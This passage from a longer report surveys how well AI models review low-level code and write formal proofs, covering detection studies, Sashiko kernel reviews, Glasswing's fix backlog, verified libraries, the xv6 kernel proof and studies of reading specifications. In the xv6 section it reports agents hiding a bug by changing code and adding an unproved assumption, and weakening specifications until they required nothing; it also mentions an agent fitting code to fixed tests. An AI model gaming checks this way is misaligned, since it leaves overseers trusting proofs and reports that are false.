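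AI models can also find the kinds of fault that they leave in their own code. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its Claude models found, including a repeated nonce and a missing check for tampering in wolfSSL, an encryption library common in small devices. It also lists code in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels that used memory after releasing it. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude's findings across 25 projects included protections that were silently switched off, and that some of the findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for secure remote logins.

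### How many known flaws a review catches

*Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) examined 2,315 fragments of C, C++ and C# from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers ran four static analysis tools on the fragments, checked the most suspicious by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. Of these, 31 were in code ChatGPT had written and 25 in code users had pasted in. In September 2025 the researchers asked three models to find and fix the security problems in each fragment.

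| Model | Found | Repaired | Found but not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 of 56 | 42 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 of 56 | 43 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 44 of 56 | 44 | 1 |

The repaired column includes one or two flaws per model that the model corrected without mentioning. A year earlier, GPT-4o found only 18 of 32 flaws, and today's models would probably do better still.

Using all three models would have caught 50 of the 56 flaws. The six that all three missed included both cases in which a program used an unchecked number to pick an item from a list in memory, a mistake that a driver could easily make with a number from its device. If the models' misses had been independent, the chance of all three missing a given flaw would have been 10/56 × 12/56 × 11/56, or about 0.8%, and there would probably have been no flaw that all three missed. So several models agreeing that code is safe is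 weaker evidence than it seems.

The test was also fairly easy. The fragments averaged about 19 lines, and the researchers considered only flaws that a static analysis tool had detected, so the results don't show how well the models find flaws that such tools miss. One such flaw is the repeated nonce that CodeQL didn't detect in the study of Rust programs.

### Reviewing changes to the Linux kernel

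For kernel code, the alternative to AI review may be no review. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,633 changes proposed to Linux's memory management code in 2024 and found that 53% received no review.

Sashiko, an AI tool, automatically reviews kernel changes. According to its documentation, Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find 53.6% of the bugs that 1,000 recent kernel changes were written to fix. Human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. The test leaves out every bug that people caught, so it doesn't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers.

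Its rate of false alarms is harder to establish. The documentation puts the rate within 20%, based on limited manual checks, and calls most of those cases debatable. Some kernel developers think the rate is much higher. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) recounts that Andrew Morton wanted to make the tool a required step for memory management and cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that 60% was the share of reviews containing a real bug, not the share of comments that were right.

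The share of reviews that identify a real bug can be much larger than the share of findings that are right. For example, bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, about 2.3 per review. If 60% of those reviews identified exactly one real bug, only about 26% of the findings would be right. The true share is unknown because bexelbie did not measure correctness, and it may be much higher because one review can identify several real bugs.

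About 12% of the findings concerned how new code interacts with code already in the kernel. Checking these interactions is a promising use of AI review, since Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models writing code do worst when a safeguard depends on something outside that code. Another 9% described bugs that existed before the change, so someone who asks about their own driver may receive a warning about a part of Linux they never touched.

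Lin's team built a different reviewer, FLINT, which extracts rules from old discussions among kernel developers. One rule requires code that must keep running, such as code that writes files to a disk, to have a fallback in case a request for memory fails. FLINT gives the model the relevant rules and links each warning to the discussion behind it. Its false-alarm rate was 35%, and the same approach without the rules had a rate about 1.6 times as high. The links let a kernel developer check a warning quickly, but a non-expert may not understand the discussion any better than the code.

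A non-expert can run Sashiko on code stored on their own computer. However, it may find different bugs each time it reviews the same code, so another run might always find something new.

### Does it matter which model does the review?

The simplest precaution is to start a new conversation for the review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate their own code changes as more correct and less risky in the conversation that produced them than in a new one.

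Choosing a different model may help too, but the evidence is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models then reviewed them. On a score that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from Claude working in a new conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, scored slightly worse than Claude working in the original conversation.

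The models found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The pair also found more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, but that difference could be due to chance, so the gain over Claude alone may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song also had no raw output for Claude's reviews and excluded one run because its source was uncertain. The errors were not specifically security faults, and none of the code was low-level, so applying the result to drivers is an inference.

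The style of code may also affect how models judge it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own programs over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one program in a pair had documentation, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. After the researchers made the programs' style uniform, no significant preference for a model's own code remained. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) suggests that self-preference is also weak where a computer can check the answer. Neat comments in an AI-written driver might therefore lead any reviewing model to rate the code too highly, although neither study tested this.

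The model that reviews code best today probably won't stay the best for long. In the CIRCL audit, Claude Opus 4.6 found most of the bugs and GPT-5.3 mostly confirmed them. Chaliasos and Pham repeated the scan a few weeks later with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the roles were reversed.

### How reassuring is a clean report?

Suppose that half of all AI-written drivers contain one serious fault and that a reviewer finds 80% of these faults, about the rate in Belozerov's study. Of 100 drivers, 50 are faulty, and the reviewer catches 40 of these and misses 10. If it also passes all 50 sound drivers, 60 drivers receive a clean report, and 10 of those (17%) are faulty. If the reviewer finds only 53.6% of the faults, as Sashiko did, that share rises to about 32%.

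So a clean report makes a fault less likely, but it can still leave more risk than most people would accept in code that controls their whole computer. The true numbers for AI-written drivers are unknown. A driver that starts with several faults is also more likely to still have one after review.

An AI model also can't find every problem by reading the code. One that read only the driver could not have explained why the Lenovo laptop lost its firmware settings.

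### Finding faults is faster than fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and security researchers access to its models to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and records them in a public ledger. By 2 November its models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws.

The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, about 4% of the reported flaws were fixed. Anthropic's figure is 629, or about 12%. It includes every fix that maintainers have released, while the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

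The trend in fixes also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is a harsh critic of the project. But Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 when Garrity examined it in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Fixes were still being made, but they were far behind discoveries. Some of the gap should close with time, because maintainers can't fix every new report at once.

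Anthropic says independent human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. External firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws by November. zkSecurity has the same problem. Its scans of more than 200 cryptographic projects produced over a thousand candidates, which its experts have to check one by one.

A person with a single driver has no such queue, and a coding agent can write a repair in minutes. But somebody still has to decide whether the reported fault is real, which a non-expert can't do.

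### When the reviewer is wrong

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities and nine still needed assessment. Anthropic lists a much higher share of reviewed findings, 94.2%, as valid, but that figure covers only the one-sixth of candidates that external firms had examined, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The curl results also come from only one project.

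Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, knows the program well enough to reject a wrong report, but a non-expert can't check whether a report is right. In Belozerov's study, each of the three models reported several weaknesses in a single harmless line of code that wrote a message to an error log. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers' account for general readers, compares AI review to a very sensitive alarm.

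A false alarm might lead a developer to add a new bug, though people usually assume the developer will ignore it, as iabervon (2026) noted in *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the news site LWN. The comment offers no measurements, but its argument applies especially to non-experts, who will probably tell the agent to fix everything on the list. If the list includes a race condition that doesn't exist, the agent may add a lock that sleeps where kernel code must not sleep, which can freeze the machine.

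Severity ratings don't solve this problem. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. In the CIRCL audit, the AI rated four of the seven bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. For the bug it rated lower, the AI had recognised a well-known attack but assumed that programs using the library would prevent it. Cloudflare rates bugs by their effect on its own services, so some of its low ratings might not apply elsewhere. Still, a user who fixes only the bugs that the AI rates critical may leave a serious one in place.

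### Checking the repair

A model can correctly identify a bug and still fail to fix it. All three models in Belozerov's study found the same buffer overflow, but none of them repaired it. A non-expert who received the diagnosis and the new code together would have had good reason to think the problem was gone.

The study also provides little evidence on whether repairs break anything else. Many of the fragments were incomplete and couldn't compile, so the researchers judged the repairs by reading them and running the static analysis tools again. Al Mamun and Uddin's repairs damaged some good programs, so repaired code needs to be tested again, as Abtahi and Azim did with their firmware. According to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*, Greg Kroah-Hartman accepts security fixes found by an AI model for one collection of Linux drivers only if the person submitting them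 has tested them on the actual device and can explain how.

Non-experts can ask the reviewing model for evidence they can observe. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI scanning project, treats any report without a reproducible demonstration as unconfirmed. His project checks each finding and prepares a demonstration before contacting maintainers, who have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports. For a memory fault in a driver, the demonstration could be a test that makes the kernel's memory checker raise a warning. The user can run the test in a virtual machine before and after the repair, then check that the device still works.

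This works best for faults that produce a clear warning. The CIRCL bug gave none, because every authorised reader could still open their messages. To test for it, someone has to try opening a message with only one part of the secret, and they must already know that the attempt should fail.

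## What does a formal proof guarantee, and what does it leave out?

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do. Such a proof can cover every possible input, which testing rarely can. But it guarantees only what the specification states, and only if all the proof's assumptions are true.

AI models can now write these proofs for real systems software, and in 2026 two researchers used such models to verify a small operating system kernel. None of the work discussed here had a non-expert verify an AI-written driver, firmware or cipher, so we can only infer what a proof could do for such a person.

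### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a network driver receives messages that start with a length, n, from 0 to 65,535, but has room for only 1,500 bytes. Before copying a message, it calls a small function that returns 1,500 if n is greater than 1,500 and returns n otherwise. The specification requires that the result never exceed 1,500 and that any n up to 1,500 be returned unchanged.

If n is greater than 1,500, the function returns 1,500, which is within the limit, and the requirement to leave n unchanged doesn't apply. Otherwise, it returns n unchanged, which is also within the limit. These two cases cover every n, so the function meets its specification for all 65,536 lengths.

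If the programmer had typed 1,501 in the comparison by mistake, the function would return a length of 1,501 unchanged, and the proof would fail at that step. Only one length triggers this fault, so random tests could easily miss it.

When code repeats a step, the proof shows that some fact, called an invariant, is true before the first repetition and that each repetition keeps it true. This covers any number of repetitions, which nobody could do by listing them all. A kernel's invariant might be that no application can change the kernel's memory, and every part of the kernel then has to preserve it.

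Real proofs are too long to check by hand. People write them in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, and a small program called the checker accepts or rejects each step. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that a suitable checker is a few thousand lines long. Lean has several independent checkers, as he explains in his 2026 talk *Lean*. Proof has a great advantage over AI review because the checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it.

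However, the checker does not examine everything that matters. The proof above concerns source code, so the user still has to trust the compiler that turns it into instructions and the processor that runs them. The proof also doesn't cover the surrounding code. If the driver calls the function but then copies n bytes anyway, the driver is unsafe even though the proof is valid. The verification boundary is the line between code that a proof covers and code that people trust without one. People also have to trust the specification, since the checker can't determine whether it matches what the user wanted.

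### Verified software before AI

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, which contains only the most essential functions of an operating system. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof rules out crashes and operations whose results C leaves undefined.

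The proof still leaves out much of what makes drivers difficult. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) points out that the verified kernel runs on a single processor core and checks for interrupts at only a few points. The proof also excludes devices that write directly to memory, as network and graphics cards do.

HACL* is a verified cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote over many years. Its 245,000 lines of F*, a language for writing code and proofs together, generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which Firefox and Linux use. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who worked on the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that it had several bugs in nine years of use. Twice the specification was wrong. More often, users found faults in the unverified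 C that connects the library to different kinds of computer, which is only 1,800 lines long, or about 1% of the size of the generated code.

The HACL* proofs cover F* code, so what they guarantee about the final program also depends on the compilers that produce it. This is why Schneider and colleagues could find timing leaks in compiled versions of the library.

### When AI writes the proof

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write the proofs it requires, and for most software the work cost more than the bugs it would prevent. He thought AI could make it far cheaper. The model's mistakes would matter less because the checker would reject an invalid proof and the model would have to try again. He also thought AI-written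 code increased the need for proof, because he would rather see a proof that the code is correct than have people review all of it. He expected writing the specification to become the hard part, since it still takes expertise, though it is much quicker than writing the proof.

De Moura makes a similar argument but puts more emphasis on the weakness of tests. An AI model can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, as Privacy International's agent did. He argues that nobody can game a proof this way, because it covers all inputs. He also thinks the company that sells the AI model should not supply the checker. De Moura has an obvious interest in Lean's success, although it is free and a nonprofit develops it.

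De Moura's main example is lean-zip. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. Claude worked with little human guidance and no special training in proofs. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved several facts about it. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that this took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof.

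The main theorem covers every sequence of bytes, *data*, that is smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, and every compression level, *level*. For all of these:

decompressSingle(compress(*data*, *level*)) = ok *data*

Here "ok" means that decompression succeeds. Put simply, anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the same file back.

The theorem covers only files smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes). Files of that size or larger may well work, since the limit comes from the proof and not from the compression method. Claude gave the proof a fixed allowance of steps, and the limit keeps the data within that allowance. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. His slides describe the result as proved "for every possible input", which is not quite true. Someone who can't read the theorem would have no reason to doubt that claim.

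The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker's file may come from another source, so the safety of decompressing it depends on other theorems and on Lean's own protections against memory faults.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer who blogs as kirancodes describes testing those protections by having Claude attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed more than 105 million runs without finding any memory faults in lean-zip's own code.

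They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems and accepted the declared size of a file's contents without checking it. A 156-byte file could declare an enormous size and make the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program handles such a file without trouble, so here an unverified program was more robust than a partly verified one.

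The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. Lean-zip's proofs relied on the runtime being correct. If a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime's size calculation could wrap round to a small number, and the program would then write far beyond the block it received. The fault affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, when a fix was awaiting approval.

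A compression library such as zlib is easier to verify than a driver. De Moura acknowledges that zlib has a clear published standard and does one thing at a time. A driver has to deal with a device that may not behave as its manual describes and with interrupts that can arrive at any moment.

### Faults inside the verification boundary

Verified code can also have faults in the specification or the proof itself. Nadim Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. (The paper now calls their developer CE Labs, the name of a spin-off that Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced in June.)

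Nine of the thirteen bugs were in unverified code. One caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter that supplied nonces silently returned to zero after reaching its maximum, so the program began to reuse nonces. A proof that the cipher's arithmetic is correct would not prevent this, because the fault is in how the surrounding code uses the cipher.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software, explains three of them. These concern ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on encryption keys, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

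ML-KEM shrinks certain numbers to save space and later expands them. At one setting, the expansion ends with a division by 16. To round correctly, a program should add 8, half of 16, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664, a number from the shrinking step, so it turned 0 into 104 (1,664 ÷ 16) instead of 0.

The code that users ran did this correctly, so it did not match its own specification. The checker should have caught the mismatch, but the project's settings made it accept that part of the proof without checking it. A second mistake left a step out of the specification for encryption, and again the code was correct. The third mistake was in a proof, which stated that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. A bit can hold only 0 or 1. The default settings skipped this proof because it was slow to check, yet the project's documentation listed that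 part of the code as fully verified.

The remaining fault was in the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that the proofs relied on a false description of certain processor instructions. A checker may accept a false conclusion if the proof starts from a false assumption, even if every step is valid. A mistaken description of a device could undermine a driver's proof in the same way.

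Bhargavan, then Cryspen's chief research scientist, published his reply to Kobeissi's first findings before these four became public. He wrote that verification does not remove every bug and that its guarantees cover only the verified parts. Users also have to trust the compilers, the system libraries and the tools that translate code for the proof. Symbolic Software later criticised one of those tools, Hax, in *The Verification Facade* (2026). Bhargavan also pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release version.

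He accepted responsibility for one of the early faults. It was in unverified code that replaced a processor instruction on machines without it. His own computer had the instruction, so his tests never ran the replacement. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the fault produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software presented its three ML-KEM findings as a refutation, but it doesn't report that any of them made the running program give a wrong answer. The stronger criticism is that the documentation listed "yes" for verification where the checker had skipped the proof, so a user who relied on that label was trusting a proof that nobody had completed. Bhargavan said that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise.

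Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon Web Services, but the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented the limits and how regularly they ran the proofs. Anyone who wants to rely on a verified library should therefore find out which parts the proof covers and whether the checker runs on all of them. A non-expert can ask those questions but may not be able to judge the answers.

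### A kernel verified in 102 days

AI has improved quickly at proofs about systems software. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two AI models recognised an seL4 proof problem but could not correctly use a standard technique for solving it. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* argued that Claude Code, a general coding agent, could write whole proofs in Coq and do better than systems built for the purpose.

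Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used Claude Code for a much larger project, verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of human-written kernel code. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. It produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and supporting material, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of these, and other tools generated the rest.

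The proof applies to the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers several processor cores running at once, interrupts at any moment and sudden power cuts. The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. For example, if the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or an error from a permitted list.

But the theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, so a kernel that froze would still satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it responds. The proof also doesn't rule out one program's secrets leaking to another.

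The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that comes with it. One had stayed hidden because people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a hardware simulator. QEMU starts with a certain memory feature on, but the processor standard says it should start off. On hardware that follows the standard, the kernel would not have handled the consequences of the feature being off. A user who judged the kernel by running it in QEMU would not have noticed this bug.

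The project also produced evidence against de Moura's view that nobody can game a proof. When the researchers asked an agent to verify a function containing a bug the agent hadn't noticed, it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug. Other agents made proofs easier by weakening the specifications, sometimes until the specifications required nothing of value. The checker accepts such proofs because they are valid for the altered specification.

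Even the researchers overlooked one empty result for a time. The theorem about crash recovery assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk, not with the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

In response, they kept specifications and proofs in separate files, told agents which files to change, and used a command that lists a theorem's assumptions. Understanding the final theorem still takes considerable work, because it rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the processor model. That is about 70% of the length of the kernel. A non-expert who lets an agent choose both the theorem and the proof has little protection against the same tricks.

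The agents also depended heavily on the two researchers' expertise. The researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, most of them short, though some set out the structure of the whole proof. The agents were poor at finding useful abstractions and at planning proofs about simultaneous execution, and they sometimes spent days adding material without getting closer to a result. AI has made such a proof much cheaper to produce, but this project doesn't show that someone without training could direct one.

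Once the structure was in place, updating the proof was fairly easy. A change to the source code can move instructions throughout the compiled kernel, which invalidates parts of the proof. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times, and the typical update took an agent 35 minutes. Easy updates would be useful for drivers, because they need corrections and new features, and a proof of the old version does not cover the new one.

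### What a driver's proof needs

A proof about a driver needs a model of the device, written in a form the checker can use. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) built one for a common type of network hardware and verified a driver for LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4. The driver is written in Pancake, a language with deliberately simple rules that make proofs easier. A team member with a background in systems programming but no verification experience rewrote the driver from C and verified it in about three person-months.

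| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Driver | 411 |
| Statements added to the driver for the proof | 558 |
| Model of the device | 391 |
| Model of the connection to the operating system | 298 |

The device model gives the correct address of each register and the values that the driver may write to it. When the driver reads a register, the proof usually has to work for any value in the permitted range, so it covers readings that might never occur in a test. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the driver passes on the location and length of each piece of network data without changing or losing them. The verified driver used about 10% more processor time than the C version, which made little difference to the system as a whole.

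These guarantees depend on the device behaving as the model describes. The team based the model on the manufacturer's documentation and assumed that the device starts up correctly. A similar model could have exposed the extra byte that Ubuntu's driver sent to laptops' flash chips, but only if it described what that byte did on the affected chips. It could not have predicted that a Lenovo laptop's firmware would erase its settings, because nobody knew why that happened.

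Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked their models of the processor and devices with 77 tests on QEMU, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. In one of the more serious ones, the modeled disk completed requests in the order it received them, but QEMU's disk can complete them out of order. They had to correct the model and revise the disk driver's proof. They could compare the disk and serial port models only with QEMU, not with physical devices.

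The proof also has to account for events that happen at the same time. Zhao's team avoided much of this problem by choosing a driver that runs as a single thread. They cite earlier research that attributed 19% of Linux driver bugs to simultaneous execution. The proof of xv6 handles simultaneous execution by giving each piece of memory an owner. For example, code may change a shared counter only while it owns the counter, and it gains ownership by taking the right lock. If a programmer forgets the lock, the proof fails.

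This method uncovered a fault in how xv6 sends text through its serial port. Kernel messages and application output went to the same hardware without coordination, so together they could overfill it. The proofs of the two paths worked separately, but the researchers could not combine them because each assumed that its path alone owned the port. They corrected the fault by making both paths use one lock.

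A driver in Linux or FreeBSD is harder to prove correct because it shares memory with the rest of the kernel, so a faulty driver elsewhere could overwrite its data. The proof would have to cover the other kernel code or assume that it works correctly. It would also have to include rules such as when a driver may sleep. LionsOS avoids part of this problem by running drivers as separate programs outside the kernel, but Zhao's team still had to assume that neighbouring programs follow the agreed rules for exchanging data, and that seL4 and its supporting software work correctly.

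Zhao's team had a verified compiler to turn the driver into machine instructions, but they also trusted the tool that translates Pancake for the proof, which they had not yet verified. Earlier projects verified drivers for serial ports and a simplified hard disk, but Zhao's team knew of no previous proof for a realistic, fast driver. None of the projects described here verified a driver like the hobbyists', for a full-sized kernel such as Linux or FreeBSD. For ZioMario's graphics card, the most valuable theorem would be that the card can reach only its virtual machine's memory. Proving it would require a model of how the card accesses memory and of the hardware that restricts that access.

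Some firmware may be easier to verify, because a simple device can run one program without an operating system. Zhao's team describes a project by Erbsen and colleagues that verified a small embedded system of this kind, including its network driver, though the system ran about ten times slower. The proof covers a single processor core and excludes interrupts and devices that write directly to memory. Firmware that uses either would need a broader proof, and its developers would still have to describe the hardware correctly.

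## Can a user who cannot read code check a specification?

With a formal proof, the user does not have to read the code, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes the right behaviour. Non-experts can often tell whether an example shows what they wanted, but they are much less likely to notice a missing requirement. In low-level code, the missing requirement may be the one that keeps their data safe. The experiments on this question used robots, coloured lights and ordinary programs, so applying their results to drivers, firmware or cryptographic code is an inference.

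*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes the optimistic case using Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short although its proof runs to hundreds of pages. If a computer checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. Miranda accepts that this is still difficult, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Software specifications can also be far longer than Fermat's theorem. The xv6 proof, for example, relies on thousands of lines of definitions.

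### A specification that sounds complete

Suppose a non-expert asks for a program to encrypt a diary, and the coding agent offers to prove that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. For every key *k* and message *m*:

decrypt(*k*, encrypt(*k*, *m*)) = *m*

Suppose both functions return the message unchanged. Encrypting "hello" gives "hello", and decrypting that gives "hello" again. The equation is true for every key and every message, so the checker accepts the proof even though the program keeps nothing secret.

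The specification needs a requirement about people without the key, and it is easy to write one that is too weak. If the encrypted message only has to differ from the original, a program can replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, which turns "hello" into "ifmmp". If the requirement is that nobody without the key can recover the whole diary, a program can leave the first page readable and encrypt the rest.

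Cryptographers use a stricter requirement. An attacker picks two messages of the same length, and the program encrypts one of them, chosen at random, with a secret key. The attacker must not be able to guess which one it was noticeably better than chance, even after having messages of their choice encrypted with the same key. The programs that produce "hello" and "ifmmp" both fail, because the attacker can tell from the output which message was encrypted. A program that uses the same nonce every time also fails, because the attacker can have one of the two messages encrypted beforehand and compare the results. A program can meet this requirement without detecting tampering, and a proof that it does meet it usually has to assume that the underlying cipher is hard to break.

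A non-expert would probably not notice that the original specification doesn't require secrecy. It covers locking the diary and opening it again, which is all the owner does with the program. Secrecy concerns whether someone else can read the diary, and the owner may never meet that person. To see the gap, the owner would have to imagine a useless program that still satisfies the specification.

Experts can miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only items that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared item to appear in the result.

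An automated check found that mistake by altering a correct result and testing whether the specification rejected the altered version. The diary specification could easily pass the same check, since it would reject a program that returned "jello" instead of "hello", but no single input and output can show whether a program keeps messages secret.

### How well people read specifications

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested 62 adults, most of whom were unfamiliar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how a team of robots could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the full set guaranteed a win,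 so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The diary's owner could make the same mistake by thinking of a program that encrypts properly, seeing that it satisfies the specification, and not checking whether a program that fails to encrypt would satisfy it too.

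The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications were no longer than a paragraph, according to MIT News (2023). But the task was new to everyone, and the team did not claim that people would do equally badly with real robots.

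*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up with 55 people, some of whom had to draw example routes before answering. To approve a specification, they had to draw three routes that met it and won. To reject one, they had to draw a route that met it and lost. Some of them were also told whether their routes met the specification. People who drew routes scored 66% without this feedback and 67% with it, compared with 62% for people who drew none, but the differences were not significant. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have scored 50%.

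Other experiments looked at which mistakes people make. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, a notation that describes how a system behaves over time with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After a first round with 90 students to identify likely mistakes, it tested three more groups, mostly with questions about a panel of coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later tested further groups, including people connected with a research symposium on a variant of this logic.

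| Group | Wrong when explaining a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people connected with the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students new to the logic | 48% | 66% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences between their results mean little. But every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when explaining them, and even the researchers made quite a few.

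The most common writing mistake in the 2022 study was to leave out "always". Suppose a driver's specification requires that if a request arrives, the driver answers in the next step. This sounds like a permanent rule in English, but in the logic, without "always", it applies only to the first moment, so a driver could satisfy it and ignore every later request. "Until" also caused trouble. In this logic, "the light stays red until it turns green" requires that the light eventually turn green, and nine of the 11 students in the last round showed signs of missing this.

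*SpecSyn* (2026) reports more favourable results. People who had learned about a verification tool in their coursework rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions for clarity and for capturing what the program should do. But ratings don't measure how accurately people can check a specification, and participants in the robot experiment preferred a format that didn't make them more accurate.

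### When an AI model writes the specification

Most non-experts would have an AI model write the specification as well as the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested model-written specifications on 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 that gave wrong answers. Three models wrote specifications from the task description and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. A verification tool then tried to prove that the program met the specification. The proof should succeed for correct programs and fail for faulty ones.

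| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty share of passes, if half of all programs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

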